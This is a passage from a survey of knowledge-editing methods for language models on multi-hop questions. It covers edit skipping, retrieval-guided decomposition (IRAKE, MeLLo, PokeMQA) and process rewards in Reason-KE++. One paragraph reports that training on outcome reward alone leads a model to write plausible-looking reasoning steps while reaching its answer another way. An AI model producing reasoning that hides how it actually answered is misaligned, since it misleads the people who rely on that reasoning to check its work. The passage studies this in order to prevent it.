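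However, a high score with only relevant edits in the prompt is weak evidence that a model follows the chain. When Wu and colleagues trained the model to give just the answer, it still scored 92% in that condition. Its score fell to 38% in the condition with the most irrelevant edits, which suggests that it had been picking likely answers out of the prompt. This is another shortcut, but it comes from the prompt rather than the original training text.

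### How a written chain can skip an edit

Writing out the steps helps only if one of them uses the edited fact. Liu, Zhu and colleagues use the term "edit skipping" for cases where none does, and they trace many of these cases to subquestions that are broader or narrower than the edit.

Suppose an edit changes the US president, and the question asks where the First Lady was born. The model might start with the subquestion "Who is the First Lady of the United States?", which combines two facts, the president's identity and the president's spouse. The edit mentions only the president, so the system may not retrieve it. If it doesn't, the model answers with the old president's wife, in effect using a memorised composite fact inside a chain of thought.

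A subquestion can also be too narrow to match an edit. One edit in the benchmark places Los Angeles in Asia, but PokeMQA led the model to generate a subquestion about which state Los Angeles is in. The edit doesn't specify a state, so the model didn't use it and continued with the real geography. An edit about the country where *Danse Macabre* was created also doesn't match the subquestion "Who wrote *Danse Macabre*?"

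IRAKE searches the store of edits before it breaks up the question. If it finds a useful edit, it shows the model the question that the edit answers, such as "Who is the president of the United States?", to guide the next subquestion. It withholds the new answer at this stage because a fact that contradicts the model's memory could disrupt its reasoning. It can also copy the steps from a similar solved question, or go back and try again if the guided steps never reach an edit. Without guidance from the edits, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 42.1%. IRAKE takes about 15 seconds per question, compared with 5 for PokeMQA.

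A model can ignore the right edit even when it is in the prompt. In one example from *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains an edit naming Alan Moore, but the model relies on its old association between Iron Man and Stan Lee. In another, it links NASA to Houston despite an edit that contradicts that link. Better retrieval can't fix these errors, because the model already has the edit.

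Reason-KE++ adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. The reward covers both the steps and the answer:

R = αR_process + (1 − α)R_outcome

R_process depends on whether the model writes the right number of subquestions, how closely they match a reference chain, and how many it answers correctly. R_outcome scores the final answer, and α sets the balance between the two. This raised average accuracy from 90.2% to 95.5%.

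Rewarding only the final answer also improved accuracy, but hop accuracy, which measures whether the steps fit the question, was just 19%. A model can therefore learn to write what looks like reasoning while getting its answer another way. The process reward helps prevent this, but it needs a known chain for every training question. These chains are easy to get from MQuAKE but harder to get for questions from real users.

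### Which studies count old answers?

Overall accuracy can't show that a shortcut is gone, because accuracy can rise when the model makes fewer unrelated mistakes but still gives the old answer just as often. Of the methods in this section, only IFMET has a separate count of old answers in its main results.

| Method | Effect on a direct link | Old two-hop answers in the main results |
|---|---|---|
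| IFMET | Outcompetes it | Counted, by position of the edit |
| Redundant Editing | Outcompetes it | Not counted |
| ACE | Probably outcompetes it | Not counted |
| CaKE | Probably outcompetes it | Not counted |
| MeLLo, PokeMQA, DeepEdit, IRAKE | Avoid it if a subquestion matches the edit | Not counted |
| Reason-KE, Reason-KE++ | Avoid it if the chain uses the edit | Not counted |

Ju and colleagues also counted old answers, as did KELE, and Cohen and colleagues counted them in a sample of failures. But none of these counts, including IFMET's, shows whether an old answer came from a direct subject-answer link or from an old fact that survived the edit.

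### One edit, several remedies

In the earlier example, an edit changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship from American to British, so the capital of his country should change from Washington, D.C., to London. Here we assume that the model also has a direct link between Mathews and Washington.

IFMET first writes the new citizenship into the early layers. Its edit to the later layers needs a prompt that leads to Mathews, such as "The player on the first cover of *Sports Illustrated* was a citizen of". This teaches the model to answer "United Kingdom" in a new context, but the question also requires the step from the United Kingdom to London. The second edit may therefore add little, and the link to Washington could still determine the answer. Redundant Editing has the same weakness and a higher risk that the model answers "United Kingdom". ACE also edits the neurons that pass on the bridge entity,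 which might help, though its results for single edits on GPT-J are not encouraging.

CaKE would train the model to find the page of a book that covers Mathews's country. In the paper's test of this edit, the model answered "London", which is correct under the edit. However, CaKE's 30% score on edited bridge entities suggests that the model would fail many similar questions.

With MeLLo, the model generates a subquestion about which country Mathews was a citizen of and tentatively answers "the United States". The system retrieves the edit, the model changes its answer to the United Kingdom, and the next subquestion is about that country's capital. Because that subquestion doesn't mention Mathews, the link between his name and Washington is unlikely to affect the answer.

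But suppose the model's first sub-question is where Mathews was born. The answer is Texarkana, Texas, which doesn't contradict an edit about citizenship. The model may then go from Texas to the United States to Washington without using the edit. IRAKE would try to prevent this by suggesting the citizenship question first. Reason-KE would put the edit in the prompt and have the model state that it is relevant, and Reason-KE++ would also have trained the model to get each step right.

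The methods also differ in how easily the edit can be removed. Deleting the store or taking the edit out of the prompt would immediately bring back "Washington, D.C.", because the old fact and the direct link are both still in the model. An edit written into the weights would remain, but the direct link it competes with might remain too.
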